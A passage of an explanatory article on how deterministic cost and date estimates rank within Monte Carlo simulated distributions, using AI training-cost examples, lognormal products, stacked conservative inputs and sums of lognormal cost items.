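# Point estimates and the percentiles of Monte Carlo forecast distributions

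## What a single figure and a simulated distribution each say

A point estimate is a single number for an uncertain quantity, such as the cost of a bridge or the year in which a new technology will arrive. It usually comes from a model, which is a formula or spreadsheet that turns several uncertain inputs into one output. Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to carry the uncertainty in the inputs through to the output. A computer picks a random value for every input, runs the model on those values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a list of possible outputs. The original point estimate falls at some percentile of that list, often not the 50th.

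Cost engineers have worked with this fact for decades. *How To Make Your Cost Estimate* (2004) points out that even calling a figure "most likely" admits that other figures are possible, which makes the estimate statistical. The same issue arises with published estimates of what AI models cost to train and when AI systems will reach particular milestones.

### One cost model, run twice

The simplest model of an AI training cost multiplies chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) by the price of a chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, multiplies 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) makes the same calculation for an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team had 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days, or roughly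 1.38 million chip-hours, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 an hour. Both calculations are deterministic runs, meaning one pass through the cost model with a single value for every input.

Both inputs are less certain than a single figure suggests. The first 9.5 days of Olmo 3's pretraining used only half the cluster, and leaving out the idle half would lower the total by about $0.23 million (arithmetic on the published figures). The rental price matters more. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median of 36 advertised rates at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two series measure different things, but repeating the Olmo 3 run would cost about $3.8 million at the first price and $4.9 million at the second. A published market price is itself a summary of scattered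 quotes. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* defines the index as a weighted mean of prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces. Such a price also goes out of date quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices.

Suppose an analyst is planning a training run about the size of Olmo 3. She thinks the most likely values are 1.4 million chip-hours and $2.00 per chip-hour, so her deterministic estimate is $2.8 million. She thinks both inputs have more room to go up than down. Her 90% intervals are 0.94 to 2.5 million for the chip-hours and $1.34 to $3.58 for the price.

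To simulate the cost, she can follow the procedure in JCGM (2008), guidance from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology for laboratories that have to state how uncertain a measurement is. She first chooses how many draws to make. For each draw, the computer samples one value for every input and runs the model on those values. She then sorts the outputs from lowest to highest and reads her summaries off the list. To sample an input, the modelling program Analytica generates a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the input value with that much probability below it, according to its manual page *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation*. In the analyst's model, a random number of 0.90 would give the 90th-percentile price, $3.21.

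Here are ten invented draws from her two distributions, already in order of cost.

| Chip-hours (millions) | Price per chip-hour | Cost ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | $2.12 | 2.08 |
| 1.36 | $1.83 | 2.49 |
| 1.13 | $2.32 | 2.62 |
| 1.78 | $1.72 | 3.06 |
| 1.44 | $2.39 | 3.44 |
| 1.68 | $2.06 | 3.46 |
| 1.28 | $2.87 | 3.67 |
| 1.95 | $2.00 | 3.90 |
| 1.58 | $3.14 | 4.96 |
| 2.26 | $2.70 | 6.10 |

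The percentile rank of a figure is the percentage of draws whose output is at or below it. Three of the ten costs are at or below $2.8 million, so the analyst's point estimate has a rank of 30%. With a very large number of draws, the rank would settle at about 34%. Under her assumptions, the run therefore has about a two-in-three chance of costing more than she first quoted.

### Reading an S-curve

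Repeating the count for every possible cost, and plotting each cost against its rank, gives a curve that starts near zero, climbs steeply through the middle and flattens out near 100%. Cost engineers call it an S-curve. *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, from the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, includes one for a programme with a point estimate of $825,000. The horizontal axis shows cost, and the vertical axis shows the chance that the programme will cost that much or less. At $825,000, the curve is at about 40%. A manager can also read the curve from chance to cost. For a 50% chance of staying within budget, she needs $908,000. For a 70% chance she needs $1,096,000, which is $271,000 above the point estimate.

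The steeper the S-curve, the closer together the possible costs are. The same plot works for dates, with years along the bottom. If a year has a rank of 40%, there is a 40% chance that the event happens by then.

### Mode, median, mean and skew

The centre of a distribution can mean its mode, median or mean. The mode is the most likely value, where the distribution peaks. The median has half the probability on each side of it, so its rank is 50%. The mean is the probability-weighted average, which for a simulation is the sum of the outputs divided by the number of draws. In the table above, the median is $3.45 million, halfway between the fifth and sixth costs, and the mean is $3.58 million. The mean is higher because the one draw at $6.10 million pulls it up, whereas the median would be the same even if that draw had cost $60 million. The mode is harder to get from a simulation because one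 has to group the draws into a histogram first, and the position of the peak depends somewhat on the width of the bars.

The mean, median and mode coincide when a distribution is symmetric and has a single peak. They differ when it is skewed, meaning that one tail is longer than the other. Costs usually have a long right tail, and in such distributions the mode is usually the lowest of the three, followed by the median and then the mean. In a worked example from GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, one input is the software cost for an unmanned aircraft, with a minimum of $32.3 million, a most likely value of $35.5 million and a maximum of $52.5 million. The range extends about $3 million below the most likely value and $17 million above it.

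Both of the analyst's inputs follow a lognormal distribution, which is very common in this kind of work. A positive quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution, the bell curve. Errors therefore multiply or divide the median instead of adding to it or subtracting from it. Her median price is about $2.19, and the price is as likely to exceed $2.95 (1.35 times the median) as to fall below $1.62 (the median divided by 1.35), even though $2.95 is further from the median in dollars. The log standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, sets the width of the distribution and is 0.3 for each of her inputs. A lognormal quantity can't go below zero and has no upper limit, so it always has a long right tail. GAO observes that the simulated total cost of a programme tends towards the same shape, because so many of the individual costs also have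 long right tails.

Two inputs are positively correlated if high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. Chip-hours and price might well be, because in a shortage a team may pay more per hour and also get worse clusters, on which the run takes longer. The simulation then has to draw the two inputs together from a joint distribution, which JCGM requires whenever inputs are not independent. Suppose the logarithms of the analyst's two inputs have a correlation of 0.5. The median cost stays at $3.35 million, because high-high and low-low pairs become equally more common. But the 90% interval (from the 5th to the 95th percentile) widens from $1.7–6.7 million to $1.4–7.9 million, and the rank of her $2.8 million rises from 34% to 36%.

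### Two different things called a point estimate

People use "point estimate" for the output of a deterministic run, which comes from choosing one value per input and running the model once. They also use it for a summary of simulated outputs, usually the median or the mean, which comes from running the model thousands of times and choosing one value at the end. Readers can't tell which is meant from a sentence like "our estimate is $2.8 million". The difference matters because the median of the simulated outputs is always at the 50th percentile, while the output of a deterministic run can be at any percentile.

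JCGM's official guidance on measurement describes two ways to produce a single estimate. In the older method, a laboratory takes the mean of each input as its best estimate, runs the model once on those means, and reports the output. In the Monte Carlo method, it reports the average of all the simulated outputs. The two results agree for a linear model, which only adds inputs or multiplies them by constants, but not in general. Suppose a team has $2.8 million to spend on chip-hours, and the price per chip-hour is equally likely to be $2.00 or $3.50. Running the model once at the average price of $2.75 gives 1.02 million chip-hours. But the team will be able to buy either 1.4 million or 0.8 million, and the average of those is 1.10 million.

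The analyst's cost model is kinder, because multiplying independent inputs does preserve their means. Her deterministic run still moves around a lot depending on which value she takes from each input:

| Value used for both inputs | Chip-hours (millions) | Price | Cost ($ millions) | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.40 | $2.00 | 2.80 | 34% |
| Median | 1.53 | $2.19 | 3.35 | 50% |
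| Mean | 1.60 | $2.29 | 3.67 | 58% |

These values were calculated exactly and then rounded, assuming no correlation between the two lognormal inputs. All three rows use the same model and the same beliefs about chips and prices. An analyst could defend any of them as her best guess, yet the highest is 31% above the lowest. The middle row is a median-parameter run, a deterministic run with every input at its median. It equals the 50th percentile here because the model multiplies lognormal inputs, but in many other models it would fall at a different percentile.

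### How much of a gap could be chance

Repeating a simulation with fresh random numbers will give a slightly different rank. The size of this sampling error can be calculated because each draw either falls at or below the figure in question or doesn't. Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* treats the count as a binomial process, like counting heads in tosses of a biased coin. If the true rank is p and there are n independent draws, the standard error of the estimated rank is √(p(1 − p)/n), whatever the shape of the distribution. For a rank near 50% and 10,000 draws, this is √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point, so about 95% of simulations would come within one point of the true rank. Analytica's *Selecting the Sample Size* also arrives at 10,000 draws for that precision. With only ten draws, the standard error is about 15 points, so the 30% from the table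 of draws is compatible with a true rank of 34%.

The sampling error in a percentile is largest in the middle of the distribution when measured in percentage points of rank, but in dollars it is usually larger in the tail, where draws are sparse and a small change of rank covers a wide range of costs. Analytica uses the first measure when it calls the 50th percentile the least precise, and Vose Software uses the second when it warns that percentiles in the tails take far longer to settle. With 10,000 draws from the analyst's model, the standard error would be about $18,000 for the median cost and about $140,000 for the 99th percentile. For tail values, it is worth having the confidence interval that Dong and Nakayama give as a measure of sampling error in *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo*.

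The formula assumes independent draws. Some programs default to Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws more evenly over each input's range. This method tends to converge a little faster, so according to Analytica, the same formula is adequate there too.

The gaps that people find in practice are much larger than a standard error of half a percentile point. In the unmanned-aircraft example, the most likely costs for 32 aircraft add up to $2.47 billion. GAO puts this total at about the 15th percentile of the simulated costs, roughly 35 points below the median of $2.61 billion. Even with only 1,000 draws, the standard error would be at most 1.6 points.

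A percentile rank always depends on the distributions chosen for the inputs, and more draws do not correct bad choices. Ten thousand draws from a distribution that is too narrow will give a precise rank within the wrong distribution. This is a concern because, according to GAO, the ranges experts give have covered only 60 to 85 percent of the possible outcomes.

Once chance is set aside, the position of a deterministic figure among the simulated results depends on three things. The first is whether the single input values were modes, medians, means or perhaps targets. The second is the shape of the uncertainty the modeller gave to the inputs. If the analyst had thought her inputs symmetric and single-peaked, it would hardly have mattered whether she entered modes, medians or means. The third is how the model combines its inputs, because entering medians has different effects when the model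 multiplies inputs, adds them or waits for the slowest of several tasks. Multiplication with lognormal inputs is the easiest of these cases to work out exactly.

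## Multiplied inputs and the lognormal assumption

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a model that multiplies its inputs is adding them on a log scale. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, their logarithms are normal, and so is the sum of those logarithms. The output is therefore lognormal, and its median and the standard deviation of its logarithm determine all of its percentiles.

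### Ranks for a product of lognormals

Let the natural logarithm of input i have mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. If the inputs are independent, the logarithm of the output has mean M, the sum of the μᵢ, and variance S², the sum of the σᵢ². A figure y then has rank Φ((ln y − M)/S), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a bell curve is at most z standard deviations above the centre. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(−1) is about 16%.

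A lognormal input has its median at exp(μ), its mean at exp(μ + σ²/2) and its mode at exp(μ − σ²). Multiplying the medians gives exp(M), the median of the output. Multiplying the means gives exp(M + S²/2), which is S/2 standard deviations above the centre on the log scale and has rank Φ(S/2). Multiplying the modes gives exp(M − S²), which is S standard deviations below the centre and has rank Φ(−S). The analyst's chip-hours and price each have a σ of 0.3, so S is 0.42 and the ranks are 34% for the modes, 50% for the medians and 58% for the means, as in her table.

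The output's mode, median and mean follow the same three formulas, with M and S in place of μ and σ. So multiplying the inputs' most likely values does give the most likely output, at least when the inputs are independent lognormals. But the mode of a wide lognormal is far below its median.

Many cost models also divide, for instance by the speed of a chip. Dividing by a lognormal input subtracts its logarithm, which leaves S unchanged, and entering the medians still gives the output's median. But if a model divides one input by another with the same σ, entering both means (or both modes) also gives exactly the output's median, because the two errors cancel. The ranks Φ(S/2) and Φ(−S) therefore apply only when every input multiplies.

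### Fitting a lognormal to an interval

Analysts usually have to work out σ from an interval. If a 90% interval runs from L to U, its ends are 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre on the log scale, so the median is √(L × U) and σ is ln(U/L)/3.29. The divisor is 2.56 for an 80% interval and 1.35 for a 50% interval. If the source also gives a median, analysts can check the shape by testing whether U divided by the median equals the median divided by L.

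Britton, Al Hassan and Ring call this common ratio the error factor in their guide for aerospace engineers, *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. With an error factor of 3, the 90% interval runs from one third of the median to three times the median, and σ is ln 9/3.29, or about 0.67.

Suppose a company wants to estimate the cost of running a chatbot for a year. It multiplies the number of users, the number of questions per user and the cost per question. Each input has an error factor of 3, so S is 0.67 × √3, or about 1.16.

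| Value used for all three inputs | Users (millions) | Questions per user | Cost per question (cents) | Total ($ millions) | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0.64 | 192 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 12% |
| Median | 1.00 | 300 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Mean | 1.25 | 375 | 1.25 | 5.86 | 72% |

The highest total is about 7.4 times the lowest because each of the three inputs has a mean about 1.95 times its mode, and 1.95 cubed is about 7.4. Adding more inputs of the same width moves the totals further apart. With ten inputs, the product of the modes would be at about the 2nd percentile and the product of the means at about the 86th.

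Because the σᵢ are squared before they are added, one wide input can account for most of S. If one input has an error factor of 10 (σ = 1.40) and two have error factors of 1.5 (σ = 0.25), S is 1.44, barely more than the wide input would give alone. Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Carbon*, found a similar pattern by simulation. They estimated the carbon emissions from training 5,227 AI models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, largely by multiplying computation, hardware energy use and the carbon intensity of the local grid. They then varied these factors by 30%, 20% and 10% respectively, and attributed 66%, 27% and 7% of the resulting variance to them. Squaring 30, 20 and 10 gives shares of 64%, 29% and 7%, so the simulated shares mostly reflect the widths the team assumed.

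### Which centre does a single figure give?

A modeller who inherits a single figure has to decide what it stands for before putting a lognormal around it. Britton and colleagues work through a component with a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours. They fit the same figure as a mean, as a median and as a mode:

| 50 taken as | Fitted median, error factor 3 | Fitted median, error factor 9 | Fitted mean, error factor 9 |
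|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 122 |
| Mode | 78 | 298 | 727 |

In the first row, an engineer who treats 50 as the mean and then assumes more uncertainty gets a typical failure rate of 20 instead of 40. The mean has to stay at 50 while the right tail gets longer, so most of the probability shifts to lower values. Britton and colleagues report that treating the reported figure as the mean is the usual practice in aerospace risk assessment, often without a strong reason. They recommend treating it as the median, which doesn't move when the error factor changes. In a hypothetical choice between an established part and a redundant replacement, the design that came out safer depended on which of the three readings they used.

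They also warn that when experts are asked for 5th and 95th percentiles, they tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th, though they cite no study for this. If the chatbot company's "90%" intervals were really 50% intervals, each σ would be 1.63 instead of 0.67, and S would be 2.8. The $3 million product of medians would stay at the 50th percentile, but the product of modes would drop from the 12th percentile to below the 1st, and the product of means would rise from the 72nd to the 92nd.

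### What correlation changes

If the logarithms of correlated inputs are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them is also normal, S² gains a term for each pair of inputs, equal to twice the correlation between their logarithms times their two σ's. M does not change, so neither does the median, as with the analyst's correlated chip-hours and price.

Correlation does change the mean. Suppose each pair of the chatbot company's inputs has a log correlation of 0.5, perhaps because a popular product attracts more users and also heavier use. S rises from 1.16 to 1.64, and the true mean cost rises from $5.9 million to $11.4 million. The product of the three means is still $5.9 million, about half of the true mean, and its rank falls from 72% to 66%. The rank of the product of modes rises from 12% to 21%, because the same dollar figure is now fewer standard deviations from the centre.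 Negative correlations narrow the output and put the true mean below the product of means.

These results assume that the logs of the inputs are jointly normal, which a single correlation coefficient does not guarantee. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, multiplies two lognormal inputs with medians of 2 and 5 and calculates the probability that the product exceeds 14. It is 6.5% if the inputs are independent, and would be about 13% if their logs were perfectly correlated. If nobody knows how the inputs depend on each other, it could be anything from zero to 25%, and trying every possible correlation coefficient would still miss part of that range. The median rule can fail too, since the same kind of bound allows 10, the product of the two medians, to fall anywhere between about the 16th and 84th percentiles of the result. Only contrived forms of dependence reach those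 extremes, so the bounds are more a limit on what one can prove than a prediction of actual errors.

### Stacking cautious values

People who want a pessimistic scenario often set every input to a pessimistic value. If k independent lognormal inputs with equal σ are each set to their 90th percentile, the log of the product is 1.28kσ above its median. The standard deviation of that log, S, is only σ√k, so the scenario has percentile rank Φ(1.28√k), whatever the value of σ.

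| Number of inputs | Rank of the output with every input at its 90th percentile | Percentile each input needs for an output at the 90th |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90th |
| 2 | 96.5% | 82nd |
| 3 | 98.7% | 77th |
| 5 | 99.8% | 72nd |
| 10 | 99.997% | 66th |

For the chatbot company, setting all three inputs to their 90th percentiles gives a cost of $39 million, while the actual 90th percentile of the cost is $13 million. An optimistic scenario with every input at its 10th percentile would fall at the 1.3rd percentile. A planner who presents these two scenarios as a 10th-to-90th-percentile range is showing a range that covers more than 97% of the draws. The chance of exceeding $39 million is 13 in a thousand. Using the one-in-a-thousand chance that all three inputs exceed their 90th percentiles would understate it, because one extreme input can make up for two moderate ones.

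This problem has a long history in the assessment of health risks from pollution, where regulators wanted cautious estimates. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, also calls it "creeping safety" and shows that the gap between the intended and actual percentiles depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the percentile chosen. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measures it by the stacked figure's rank in the simulated output and by the ratio of that figure to the output at the percentile used for the inputs. For the chatbot company, this ratio is 39/13, or about 3. Cullen also examined five published simulations and found dramatic compounding in some but much less notable compounding in others.

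Under the formula, the rank depends on the inputs' relative widths and correlations, which may explain why results vary. For independent inputs, stacking 90th percentiles overshoots the most when the widths are equal. With error factors of 10, 1.5 and 1.5, stacking three 90th percentiles gives a rank of 95%, because the widest input accounts for most of the spread in the result and is itself set at its 90th percentile. Positive correlation also reduces the overshoot. With equal widths and a log correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the rank is 94%. If the inputs were perfectly correlated, the stacked scenario would be at exactly the 90th percentile.

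### The same interval with a different shape

So far every input has been lognormal. But modellers often have only an interval, which distributions of many shapes can fit. Suppose an expert gives a 90% interval from 1 to 100. The distributions below all have their 5th percentile at 1 and their 95th at 100.

| Shape | Rank of 10 | Rank of 50.5 | Median | Mean | Draws below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
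| Lognormal | 50% | 88% | 10 | 26.6 | 0% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 82% | 10 | 25.1 | 0% |
| Triangular, peak at 10 | 15% | 63% | 37.6 | 42.6 | 4% |
| Uniform | 13% | 50% | 50.5 | 50.5 | 4% |
| Normal | 9% | 50% | 50.5 | 50.5 | 5% |

A uniform distribution makes all values between two limits equally likely. A log-uniform distribution does the same for the logarithm of the value, so it puts as much probability between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. A triangular density rises linearly from the minimum to a peak, then falls linearly to the maximum.

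The table's interval, 1 to 100, has two natural midpoints. The geometric midpoint, √(1 × 100) = 10, is the median of the lognormal and the log-uniform. The arithmetic midpoint, (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, is the median of the normal and the uniform. The choice matters little for narrow intervals but more for wide ones. The arithmetic midpoint is at the 53rd percentile of the fitted lognormal when the error factor is 1.1, the 63rd when it is 1.5, the 78th when it is 3, and the 88th when it is 10. The difference also compounds when inputs are multiplied. If the chatbot company had used the arithmetic midpoint of each interval, it would have quoted $13.9 million, the 91st percentile of its own lognormal model.

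To someone who knows only an input's limits, either a uniform or a log-uniform distribution could seem neutral, but they give different results. If 1 and 100 are hard limits, 10 is at the 9th percentile of the uniform distribution and the 50th percentile of the log-uniform one. Ferson objects to assuming any shape at all. He put a simple version of the problem to a mailing list for risk analysts: one number is between 0.2 and 0.4, another is between 0.3 and 0.5, and nothing else is known. About two thirds of the 55 people who replied said only that the product is between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, and most of those drew both numbers from uniform distributions. Doing so makes products near the middle of the range more likely than products near its ends, and nothing in the question supports that.

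In another of his examples, one input is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.3 and the other is lognormal with a median of 5. Drawing the first from a uniform distribution puts a product of 1.0 at about the 15th percentile. If the first input were actually 0.2, a product of 1.0 would be at the 50th percentile. If it were 0.3, the same product would be at about the 2nd percentile.

Triangular distributions are usually built from a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, which some people find easier to name than percentiles. The percentile rank of the most likely value is its distance from the minimum divided by the whole range. A triangle through the software costs in GAO's aircraft example ($32.3, $35.5 and $52.5 million) would put the most likely cost at the 16th percentile. Lumivero (2022), which sells the simulation program @RISK, compares the triangle with the PERT distribution, a smooth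 curve with the same minimum, peak and maximum but more of its probability near the peak. In one of its examples, a software task will most likely take five weeks, with a best case of four and a worst case of ten. Five weeks is at the 17th percentile of the triangle and at about the 30th percentile of a standard PERT curve through the same three numbers.

The median rule holds for multiplied inputs if they are independent and their logarithms are symmetric around their medians, because sums of independent symmetric quantities are symmetric too. It therefore covers log-uniform inputs as well as lognormal ones, but not uniform ones. If three independent inputs are each uniform between zero and twice their midpoint, the product of their medians falls at the 66th percentile of the output. Symmetric errors in the inputs tend to lower the product. For example, halving one input and raising another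 by half gives 0.75 of the original product.

### Cutting off a tail

A modeller may want to keep the lognormal but remove values that seem impossible. The simplest way is to truncate the distribution by discarding every draw beyond a limit and spreading the discarded probability over the rest. Truncating the 1–100 lognormal at 100 removes 5% of the draws. The median falls from 10 to 9.2, and 10 moves from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The mean falls from 26.6 to 16.7, because the discarded draws contributed 40% of the original mean. With a limit of 200, the mean would be 20.9.

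So the limit matters a great deal to anyone who reports means, and it can be hard to set. Petroleum geologists have dealt with this for decades. According to *The Limitations of Lognormal Distributions*, an abstract from a geologists' convention, the exploration specialist E. C. Capen began to advocate lognormals for oil reserves in 1984, and they became the industry standard. By 1992 he was telling people to check the high values for sense and truncate them. But how big is too big is itself uncertain, and the abstract proposes using maps of the field to constrain it. (The abstract also opens with the claim that multiplying any two independent variables gives a lognormal. The product of two dice can't exceed 36, so that is wrong, although a product of many independent factors does tend towards a lognormal.)

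Truncating a normal distribution at zero removes negative costs but doesn't make it resemble a lognormal. For the 1–100 interval, truncation would lower the percentile rank of 10 from 9% to 4%, because all the draws it removes are below 10.

### When a lognormal is a reasonable choice

Many quantities in forecasting, such as costs, durations and rates, can't be negative. Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, propose a simple test for such quantities. If the mean minus two standard deviations is below zero, a normal curve is the wrong description. One study they cite gives insulin concentrations in rats as 296 ± 172, which under a normal curve would mean that 4% of the rats had negative concentrations. A lognormal with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 256 and a 95% range from 87 to 753. Limpert and Stahel estimate that scientific journals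 publish more than a thousand papers with this kind of problem every week.

*Hugging Carbon* has the same problem. For models whose developers disclose little more than model size, it combines the relative errors of the inputs by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives an uncertainty of ±90–150%, and any value above 100% would allow negative emissions. The paper also describes the range as roughly a factor of 2 to 3, which makes more sense. If 90% and 150% are standard deviations as a share of the mean, the matching lognormals spread by factors of 2.2 and 3.0 on either side of their medians.

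Limpert and Stahel also argue from the causes of variation that the lognormal should be the first choice, at least as an approximation. Chemical reaction rates depend on the product of concentrations, and populations grow by multiplying. Many small, independent effects produce something close to a lognormal when they multiply, just as they produce something close to a normal when they add. This argument applies fairly well to a forecast whose errors come in percentages, where an expert could as easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It is weaker support for using a lognormal for a single input whose range someone has guessed, because no long chain of small effects produced the guess.

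A positive, skewed quantity isn't necessarily lognormal either. The log-logistic distribution has a similar shape and a heavier tail. Fitted to the same interval from 1 to 100, it has the same median of 10 and puts 50.5 at the 89th percentile, compared with the 88th for the lognormal. But its mean is 38.8, compared with 26.6 for the lognormal. Two modellers could agree on the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, yet one could have a mean almost 50% higher than the other's, only because of values that neither had thought about.

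*Difficulties with the lognormal model in mean estimation and testing*, which is about pollution measurements, shows how sensitive the mean can be to the assumed distribution. If the logarithm of a quantity follows a t-distribution, which resembles a normal distribution with slightly heavier tails, the quantity has an infinite mean. The article suggests that distributions with thinner right tails, such as a gamma or a truncated normal, might work better. These keep the mean finite, but they also assume that extreme outcomes are rarer, so the modeller still needs a reason to believe in them. High percentiles are also sensitive to the choice of distribution. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *RAGS Volume 3 Part A ~ Process for Conducting Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2001), replacing a lognormal with a beta distribution for one input, the ingestion rate, changes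 the 95th percentile of the estimated risk.

Some inputs have an upper limit, which a lognormal lacks. For example, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves can't exceed 100%. If a modeller gives it a 90% interval of 20% to 80% and fits a lognormal, about 1.5% of the draws will be above 100%. When the model divides by this share, those draws give training costs lower than the hardware allows. A beta distribution avoids this problem because it stays between two limits.

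Ferson objects more broadly to assuming a shape, or independence, merely because it makes the calculation easier. One common remedy is to choose the distribution with maximum entropy, roughly the most spread-out one that fits the known facts. This gives a uniform distribution when only the limits are known, and a normal one when only the mean and standard deviation are. Ferson replies that choosing a distribution this way confuses an analyst's lack of knowledge with real variation in the world. He acknowledges that his case assumes probabilities are frequencies, and that most probability theorists disagree. A forecast of one future event has no frequency behind it, so the objection has less force there, and a lognormal can fairly describe what somebody believes. His practical advice applies either way. An analyst who needs an assumption to get an answer should state it in the report and say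 that this is why it is there.

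## Sums, deadlines and other models in which medians do not carry through

When a model multiplies lognormal inputs, errors above and below the medians balance on a log scale, so a median-parameter run falls at the 50th percentile. Models that add inputs, depend on the slowest of several tasks or switch between branches often have no scale on which the errors balance, so a median-parameter run can fall far from the middle of the simulated results.

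### When the median run gives the median

With one uncertain input, the median carries through if the model is monotone, meaning that a higher input always raises the output or always lowers it. If a higher input raises the output, the output is below the result of the median-parameter run exactly when the input is below its median, which happens in half the draws. Lévy (2008), in *Use of the median in physics and astronomy*, calls this the invariance property of the median. The property doesn't hold for models whose output rises and then falls as the input increases. If a crop grows best in a year of median rainfall, a run on median rainfall gives the largest possible harvest, which is at the 100th percentile.

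With several inputs, a median-parameter run gives the median output if the inputs add on some scale and are jointly symmetric about their medians on that scale. Suppose the output Y satisfies h(Y) = u₁(X₁) + … + uₖ(Xₖ), where h and each u are continuous and strictly monotone. These functions are all logarithms in a model that multiplies its inputs, and they leave values unchanged in a plain sum. Let Dᵢ be uᵢ(Xᵢ) minus its value at the median of Xᵢ. Joint symmetry means that (D₁, …, Dₖ) has the same distribution as (−D₁, …, −Dₖ). Their sum then has the same distribution as its negative, so it is equally likely to be above or below zero. Setting every input to its median therefore gives the median of h(Y) and, because h is monotone, the median of Y.

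Lévy proves that the medians of independent inputs add up to the median of their sum if each input is symmetric. Symmetry of each input is not enough when the inputs depend on each other. Suppose the errors in two cost items are equally likely to be any of the pairs (−2, −2), (−1, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, −1). Each error is symmetric around its median of 0, but the total error is −4 in one case and +1 in the other four, so the sum of the two medians is at the 20th percentile of the total.

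### Jensen's inequality

Jensen's inequality relates a model's output at the average input to its average output. If g is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards, then g(mean of X) is at most the mean of g(X). This is why the team with $2.8 million to spend could buy 1.10 million chip-hours on average, but only 1.02 million at the average price. The inequality is reversed for concave functions.

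Jensen's inequality compares a model run on the mean inputs with the mean of the model's outputs. It does not give the percentile of either, and it does not involve medians. If a model has one input and is monotone, the run on the median input falls at the 50th percentile of the outputs, however sharply the model curves. A sum is linear, so Jensen's inequality becomes an equality and the means add exactly, but the sum of the medians can still fall at a very low percentile of the total.

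If the inputs are jointly symmetric, convexity limits the rank of the median-parameter run. Each draw then has an equally likely mirror image, in which every input is equally far from its median on the other side. If the model is convex on the scale where the inputs are symmetric, the average of the two outputs is at least the output of the median-parameter run, so they can't both be below it. The run's rank is therefore at most 50%, or at least 50% if the model is concave. This argument doesn't show how far the rank is from 50%. *Spatial medians, depth functions and multivariate Jensen's inequality* proves a more general result of this kind for medians, though again only for a restricted class of functions.

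### Adding lognormal items

Suppose a project has ten independent cost items, each lognormal with a median of $1 million and a σ of 1. The planner adds the medians and quotes $10 million. But in a typical draw, a few items cost several times their median. An item that costs three times its median adds $2 million to the total, while one that costs a third of its median saves only $0.67 million.

The sum of several lognormals has no exact formula for its distribution. A common shortcut is the Fenton–Wilkinson approximation, which replaces the sum with a single lognormal that has the same mean and variance. Rook and Kerman (2015), in *Approximating the Sum of Correlated Lognormals*, trace it to R. I. Wilkinson's work at Bell Labs in the 1930s and a 1960 paper by Fenton. For the planner's project it takes three steps:

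1. Each item has a mean of exp(1/2) = 1.65 and a variance of e(e − 1) = 4.67. Multiplying both by ten gives a total with mean E = 16.5 and variance V = 46.7.
2. The matching lognormal has S² = ln(1 + V/E²) = 0.159, so S is 0.40. Its median is E/exp(S²/2), or 15.2.
3. On the log scale, 10 is 1.06 standard deviations below that median, which is close to the 15th percentile.

The sum of the modes is only $3.7 million, and on the same approximation about two draws in ten thousand would cost that little.

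These ranks are approximate because they come from a lognormal fitted by matching two moments. *Beyond Lognormal Sums* (2026), a paper on pricing financial options, points out that this method can't fully capture the skewness or the tails of a sum. The planner's total has a true skewness of 1.96, while the fitted lognormal has 1.31. Asmussen, Jensen and Rojas-Nandayapa (2014), in *Exponential Family Techniques for the Lognormal Left Tail*, warn that the method can be rather inaccurate when there are few items or σ is large, particularly in the tails. For unusually low totals, they use a saddlepoint approximation, which reweights the distribution so that the total of interest becomes its mean and then approximates it there. Applied to the ten items, their formula puts $10 million between the 12th and 13th percentiles. The lognormal fit is therefore off by about two points here, which is small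 next to the 35-point gap it was used to measure.

The gap grows with the number of items, because the total of many independent items tends to be close to the sum of their means. With 100 items instead of ten, the sum of medians would be far below the 1st percentile. In *Optimal estimates for short horizon travel time prediction in urban areas*, Žliobaitė and Khokhlov (2015) predicted journey times in St Petersburg by adding up predictions for separate stretches of road. To minimise the average absolute error, they had to use a mixture of the mean and the median for each stretch that depended on the number of stretches. Adding the means worked poorly for short routes but approached the best possible prediction for long ones. Narrower uncertainty shrinks the gap, though perhaps less than one would expect. With ten items and a σ of 0.3, the sum of medians would still be at the 34th percentile.

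The chi-squared distribution, which is also skewed to the right, shows the effect without any approximation. Lévy gives its median as 0.45 with one degree of freedom and 1.38 with two. The second distribution is the sum of two independent copies of the first, so adding medians gives about 0.9, which is at about the 37th percentile of the sum, rather than its median of 1.38.

### Correlated items

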